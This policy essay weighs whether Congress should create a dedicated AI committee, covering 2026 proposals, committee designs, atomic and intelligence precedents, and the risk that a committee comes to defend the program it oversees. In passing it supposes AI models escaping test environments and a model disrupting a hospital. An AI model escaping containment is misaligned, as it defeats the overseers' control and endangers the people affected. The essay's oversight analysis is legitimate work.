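A committee devoted only to AI could not leave the work to another panel, and it would have good reason to hire people who can read a model's logs. Several members of Congress asked for one during 2026, and most of them described a panel that would hold hearings and make recommendations. A stronger committee, like the one that once ran atomic policy, could write the law governing the program and keep the program's secrets from other members of Congress. Whether a single committee would improve on the present arrangement depends mostly on its powers.

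### The proposals of 2026

On 9 September Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked the Senate's two party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, to set up a select committee at the start of the next Congress. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had just quit and warned that the industry was rushing to build AI systems that can improve themselves. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from the senator's office, describes a committee with members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power and the job of producing "actionable legislative recommendations". Such a committee could make a company hand over records, but another committee would have to turn its recommendations into a bill.

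Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, made a similar request on 24 September. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that he wanted a committee that would "complement, not displace" the existing ones. He argued that task forces and caucuses had helped members learn about AI but could not build up expertise or oversee the subject continuously. He did not propose a membership or a detailed jurisdiction.

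Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote on 19 November to the two candidates for Senate Democratic leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. He asked them to consider a select committee with the "power and resources" to keep up with AI, which he too said could complement existing committees. He also wanted it to help with "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust", which fits badly with Gallego's idea of shared leadership and would not attract Republican votes.

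Van Hollen replied by proposing a committee drawn from both chambers. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that the committee would hear from a range of experts and develop bipartisan legislation. Van Hollen also wanted to strengthen the existing committees' oversight and bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own scientific advice until 1995. It is unclear whether the joint committee could have sent bills to the floor itself.

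The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also favored a committee of both chambers in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance for Action*. Its concern was automated AI R&D, which means using AI systems to do the research that produces better ones.

The idea also has some Republican support. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-chaired the House AI task force, told Axios (2025) in February 2025 that he was pushing for a select committee in the House. The existing committees resisted because they thought he wanted to take their jurisdiction. He said he did not mind if the resulting bills went to two or three of them, as long as there was a "nucleus" to get the work started. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, went further, suggesting either a permanent task force or a standing committee.

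### What each design could do

| Design | Effect on jurisdiction | Power over bills | Classified work | Control of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory select committee | Nobody loses any; the new committee may investigate | Recommends only | What agencies agree to share, unless a statute names the committee | None |
| Select committee that can report bills | House Energy and Commerce, House Science and Senate Commerce lose most | Writes the program's law | Possible, with cleared staff and a statutory right to notice | Can authorize spending; appropriators still decide the amount |
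| Joint committee | The same committees lose, if it can report bills | Depends on the terms that create it | Possible, with one cleared staff for both chambers | As above, if it can report bills |
| Existing committees with shared staff and a duty on the program to report to them | Nobody loses any | Unchanged | Depends on how many aides the agency admits | Unchanged |

The House already has an advisory committee of the kind Gallego described, the select committee on China. When Republicans planned it in 2023, the law firm Jenner & Block noted that it would have no legislative jurisdiction and would only investigate and recommend. It still helped question Nvidia's chief executive for nearly 12 hours. Feinstein found evidence that hearings make agency failures less likely to recur, so a panel can do some good without writing laws.

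An advisory committee would be most useful for the work Congress did worst after the Hugging Face attack, which was getting and examining OpenAI's logs. A panel that had technical staff and worked only on AI would have had little excuse for leaving that work to others.

A single AI committee would be much weaker on secret programs. If the laboratory whose model disrupted the Ohio hospital were at Oak Ridge, the committee could subpoena its director. But if the laboratory were in the CIA or a secret Pentagon program, nobody would have to tell the committee, because the laws that require notice to Congress name other committees. A resolution of one chamber can't add a committee to a statute. Congress created the intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977 but did not write their right to information into the National Security Act until 1980. An order from President Carter required agencies to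 inform them for part of that time, and President Trump has shown no sign of issuing a similar order for AI.

A select committee with power over bills would change more. At present an agency reorganization can replace the program's main overseers, as a move from Oak Ridge to Los Alamos would. If one committee in each chamber had jurisdiction over federal frontier AI programs whichever department ran them, members and staff who remembered the last accident would still oversee a program after it moved. The House would also have to amend the Intelligence Committee's exclusive jurisdiction over sources and methods, or the CIA could still keep a model's workings from the new committee.

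The difficult part would be defining the committee's subject. The atomic committee had jurisdiction over matters "relating primarily" to atomic energy, and Congress could define much of that by listing materials such as uranium and plutonium. AI has no comparable ingredient. A committee with jurisdiction over "artificial intelligence" might receive bills on hospital billing and crop insurance, while House Energy and Commerce would lose part of nearly every subject it has. A narrower grant could cover federal programs that build or test the most capable models, and reports of accidents in them. This would take less from the existing committees, but they would still argue about which models were capable enough to be covered.

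Jurisdiction over military programs is harder to settle. If the AI committee's jurisdiction excluded them, the Pentagon could run the program without the committee, and if it included them, the Armed Services Committees would probably fight it. The two chambers handled a similar problem in the 1970s by reserving seats on the intelligence committees for members of Appropriations, Armed Services, Judiciary and the foreign policy committees. The same compromise could work for AI, but a committee drawn largely from those that already authorize and fund the program would bring fewer new views.

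House rules also let the Speaker, with the House's approval, send a bill to a temporary committee drawn from the committees with jurisdiction over it. Speaker Tip O'Neill did this in 1977 with President Carter's energy plan. Several standing committees worked on their own parts under a deadline, a temporary committee put the parts together, and the House passed the bill that August. The final laws took until late 1978, largely because members disagreed about natural gas prices. A temporary committee could get an AI bill past seven panels, but it would not remain to oversee the program.

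With a joint committee, officials would explain the program once for both chambers, to one group of members with one technical staff. Secrets would also be easier to keep, since fewer people would need clearances. But the House and Senate would no longer check each other's work. To find as many faults as the separate House and Senate committees did between them, a joint committee would have to be considerably better than either one. It might be, if it pooled their money for engineers.

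Joint committees that write laws are also very rare. Congress has four permanent joint committees, on taxation, the economy, printing and the Library of Congress, and none of them normally reports bills to the floor. The chambers could create a joint committee to investigate AI by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. To give it the atomic committee's powers, both chambers would have to agree to send it their AI bills, and committee chairs in both would lose jurisdiction.

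The fourth design would keep every committee's jurisdiction and give them all a shared expert staff. The Joint Committee on Taxation is a useful precedent because its importance comes mainly from its staff. Its economists and lawyers serve the tax committees of both chambers, estimate what tax bills would raise, and can examine confidential tax returns. A similar staff for AI might examine a program's test logs for any committee with jurisdiction. It would also ease the problem in Gailmard's model, because a single committee could ask for an audit without hiring its own specialists.

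Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment would serve a similar purpose and would not need a new charter, because Congress closed the office by cutting off its money and never repealed the 1972 law that created it. Its governing board had equal numbers of senators and representatives, and of Republicans and Democrats. The office did some classified work, including a 1988 study of missile defense that went to Congress in both a secret and a public version. But if every committee relied on the same analysts, they would all miss whatever the analysts missed.

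No staff can force an agency to turn over its records without help from a committee or a statute, so Congress would have to require the program to report to each of the committees. In 2024 the Senate AI Working Group, four senators led by Schumer, encouraged the executive branch to share updates on its AI work "in a timely fashion". Two years later senators were still asking to see the administration's framework for testing models. A binding requirement would have to become law, so Trump could veto it, though a veto would be harder if the requirement were in the annual defense bill.

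The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* offers another alternative to a new committee. It recommends that Congress pass laws on incident reporting and whistleblowers, and give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing office, at least $84 million a year. These measures are mainly about private companies, but they would also help Congress judge a program in the Energy Department or the Pentagon, because a civilian office could give a second opinion. They would help less if Commerce ran the program, since the office would be testing its own department's work.

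None of the four designs would give a new committee the final decision on money. Even at its most powerful, the atomic committee only authorized spending, and other committees appropriated the money. An AI committee would have the final decision only if the chambers also gave it the power to appropriate, as the House did with its military committees from 1885 to 1920. The appropriators would resist that at least as strongly as the other chairs.

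### What the party leaders have decided

House Democrats could create a select committee by a simple majority vote on 3 January. The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) predicts that decisions about select committees will appear in the rules package that the House adopts that day. The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (2026) found no announcement of the package's contents as of 30 November.

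In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' nominee for Speaker, would not rule out a select panel on AI, according to Lau and colleagues. They also cite Semafor's November report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. Those leaders will have an advantage in January because Jeffries will need them to advance the rest of his agenda.

The best clue to what Jeffries will do may be the Democratic commission on AI he set up in December 2025. *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), from Representative Zoe Lofgren's office, lists Lofgren and Frank Pallone among the commission's co-chairs. They were the senior Democrats on Science and on Energy and Commerce, the two House committees with the most to lose from a single AI committee. If Jeffries wants a select committee, an advisory one with seats for those two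 would cause him the least trouble.

Creating a select committee would be harder in the Senate, where opponents can filibuster the resolution as they can a bill. Hickenlooper's committee would need at least four Republican votes if the rest of the party objected. Adding a permanent committee to the Senate's standing rules would be harder still, since ending debate on a rules change takes two-thirds of the senators voting. According to The Korea Times' *Schumer defeats leftist challenge to lead US Senate Democrats* (2026), Schumer said his caucus would discuss at length whether to change or abolish the filibuster. A resolution of one chamber does not need Trump's signature.

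Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired Senate Commerce in 2026, opposed a single AI committee, saying in an Associated Press report carried by WFTV that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". That is a fair objection to a committee that would write AI laws, but Gallego, Luján and Hickenlooper had each described a weaker body. Cruz also said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, so he might accept a panel that only investigated. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, will probably take over Commerce, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026), and would then have the same jurisdiction to protect.

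Other Democrats were cautious. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, told the Associated Press he would "want to see the specifics", including which topics the committee would cover. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent expected to lead the health and labor committee, also did not immediately endorse the idea. Wyden was right to ask, since neither Luján nor Hickenlooper had said what the new committee's jurisdiction would be.

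On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer by 38 votes to 12, according to WPXI's *The Latest*, rejecting the only candidate who had promised a joint committee. The campaign was largely about how hard to fight Trump, so the result should not be read as a vote on AI. Lau and colleagues reported that day that Schumer had not said where he stood on a committee. His spokeswoman had told the Associated Press that he was working closely with the incoming heads of committees on an AI agenda, which sounds like a plan to use existing committees. He named his leadership team on 3 December, and *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) lists party posts such as whip and conference secretary. No decision on an AI committee had become public by then.

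Schumer has a practical reason to want an AI committee. WPXI reports that some senators withheld their support in the leadership race while negotiating over committee assignments. A new committee would give him more seats to offer a caucus that has just gained nine members. If it were only advisory, it would take nothing away from existing committee chairs.

Lau and colleagues describe a less formal effort in the House, the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran, with more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions, they plan to use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out the cause and inform Congress. A caucus can't issue subpoenas, so it would depend on whoever had the logs to share them voluntarily.

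### What happened to earlier attempts

In 2023, Schumer tried a substitute for a committee. At nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums, senators heard from technology executives and other experts. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, consider this a serious mistake. They run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, and had urged Schumer at the time to hold public hearings. They argue that the secrecy kept the press and public from understanding the proposals, which contributed to the failure of several bipartisan bills. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

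The forums were not completely secret. Senator Chuck Schumer's office published participants' prepared statements on national security in *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, but these don't show what a senator asked or whether a witness avoided the question. The senators' report in May 2024 endorsed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defense. Hickok and Rotenberg complain that it contained little about safeguards.

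The 2024 House task force had a similar result. Its 273-page report recommended regulating AI sector by sector and taking an "incremental approach", according to the Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024). Regulating by sector would leave the work with the committees that already oversee each industry. This might be expected, since the task force's 24 members sat on 20 of those committees. The Center for AI Policy counted one use of the word "catastrophic" in the report, in a footnote.

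These bodies could not report bills, so their records are poor evidence of what a committee with more power would do. The standing committees had that power during the same years and did not produce a law on frontier AI either. Disagreement over whether to regulate probably mattered more than how the committees were organized.

Climate change is a closer comparison. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi wanted a House select committee on global warming, and John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, fought it. They settled on a committee, chaired by Ed Markey of Massachusetts, that could hold hearings but could not report bills. It could also issue subpoenas, and in 2008 it voted to subpoena the Environmental Protection Agency over its response to a Supreme Court ruling on greenhouse gases. But when the House passed a major climate bill in 2009, the bill came through Energy and Commerce, where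 Markey chaired a subcommittee. Republicans ended the select committee when they took the House in 2011. An advisory AI committee could easily do respectable work and be ended just as quickly.

Expert commissions have done no better at persuading Congress to reorganize itself. In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It proposed either a joint committee modeled on the former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or a single committee in each chamber that could both authorize and appropriate. Congress adopted neither proposal, though the Senate followed the commission's advice to remove term limits on its Intelligence Committee. In 2007 the House set up a panel of appropriators and Intelligence Committee members to advise on intelligence spending. The panel lasted four years.

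The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to develop a national cybersecurity strategy, recommended in March 2020 that each chamber establish a cybersecurity committee with power over legislation. Four of its members were serving in Congress, including its co-chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, but neither chamber created the committee.

Both commissions had far more success in changing the executive branch than in changing Congress. Congress created the Director of National Intelligence within five months of the 9/11 Commission's report, and a National Cyber Director within a year of the Solarium Commission's. A new committee takes power from chairs who can vote against creating it, whereas the officials who lose power to a new executive office have no vote in Congress. Congress may therefore find it easier to create a national AI program than a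 committee to oversee it.

### Would a sole overseer become the program's advocate?

The main argument against giving one committee all the power is that it may come to defend the program it oversees. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy pressed for faster development and left the weapons plants to judge their own safety. Members who have written the law creating a program, argued for its budget and perhaps brought one of its data centers to their state or district would find it awkward to announce that the program was unsafe.

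Industry money could have the same effect. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* cites a campaign finance review by the news organization The Lever, which reported that the five Democrats on Jeffries's AI commission had received unusually large support from AI-linked donors. The donations do not show that anyone changed a policy, but companies that now have to win over half a dozen committee chairs would find it simpler to focus on one. The same article reports that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI executives and investors, spent more than $8 million to defeat one House candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law.

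More than 50 advocacy groups responded to this danger by focusing on who would chair the committees. Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* describes the letter they sent two days after the election, which asked both leaders to choose chairs who favored binding rules and refused money from the industry's political funds. The right chair would help under any design, but the choice would matter much more with a single committee, because outsiders ignored by its chair would have fewer places to go.

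Term limits could help keep members from becoming attached to a program, but they also leave members less time to understand it. The 9/11 Commission wanted unlimited terms on the intelligence committees for that reason. The House still limits service on its committee, while the Senate does not. Losing experienced members would hurt oversight of a subject as technical as AI. Congress could instead limit only the chair's term. It would also have to consider the staff, since Admiral Rickover influenced the atomic committee partly through its aides.

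Congress could also require the committee to publish a report every year, with a classified annex where necessary. The report could include the same few figures each time, such as the number of times a model got out of its test environment and the number of days between the first alert and the notice to Congress. These would be harder to make flattering than a general account of the program's progress. The minority should be able to add its own views, as the Republicans on the Senate Intelligence Committee did to the study of CIA interrogation.

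A separate safety board would help the most, because it would not depend on the committee's willingness to criticize a program the committee supported. The board would need more than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board originally had, including a legal right to enter waived programs and enough engineers to repeat some of the tests. It could only advise unless Congress also gave it the power to suspend tests. A different committee should approve its members and budget, since the AI committee might otherwise underfund it.

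The simplest protection would be to let the other committees keep their right to investigate. The atomic committee was hard to challenge largely because other members of Congress could not find out what it knew. An AI committee could have the main responsibility and the best technical staff while the House Oversight and Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs committees received the same accident notices. For a secret program, this would mean clearing a few more members and aides, far fewer than the thousands of people who might work on it.

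With those protections, a committee that could report bills would probably oversee a national AI program better than the present arrangement does, particularly if the program moved between agencies. Without them, an advisory committee would be safer, because a panel with no law or budget of its own has much less to defend. It would also help to create the committee early. Congress created the atomic committee after the bomb, when the factories were already built and an arms race would soon begin. If it created an AI committee before there was a national program, members could decide what they wanted to know about accidents before any had happened that they would have to explain.
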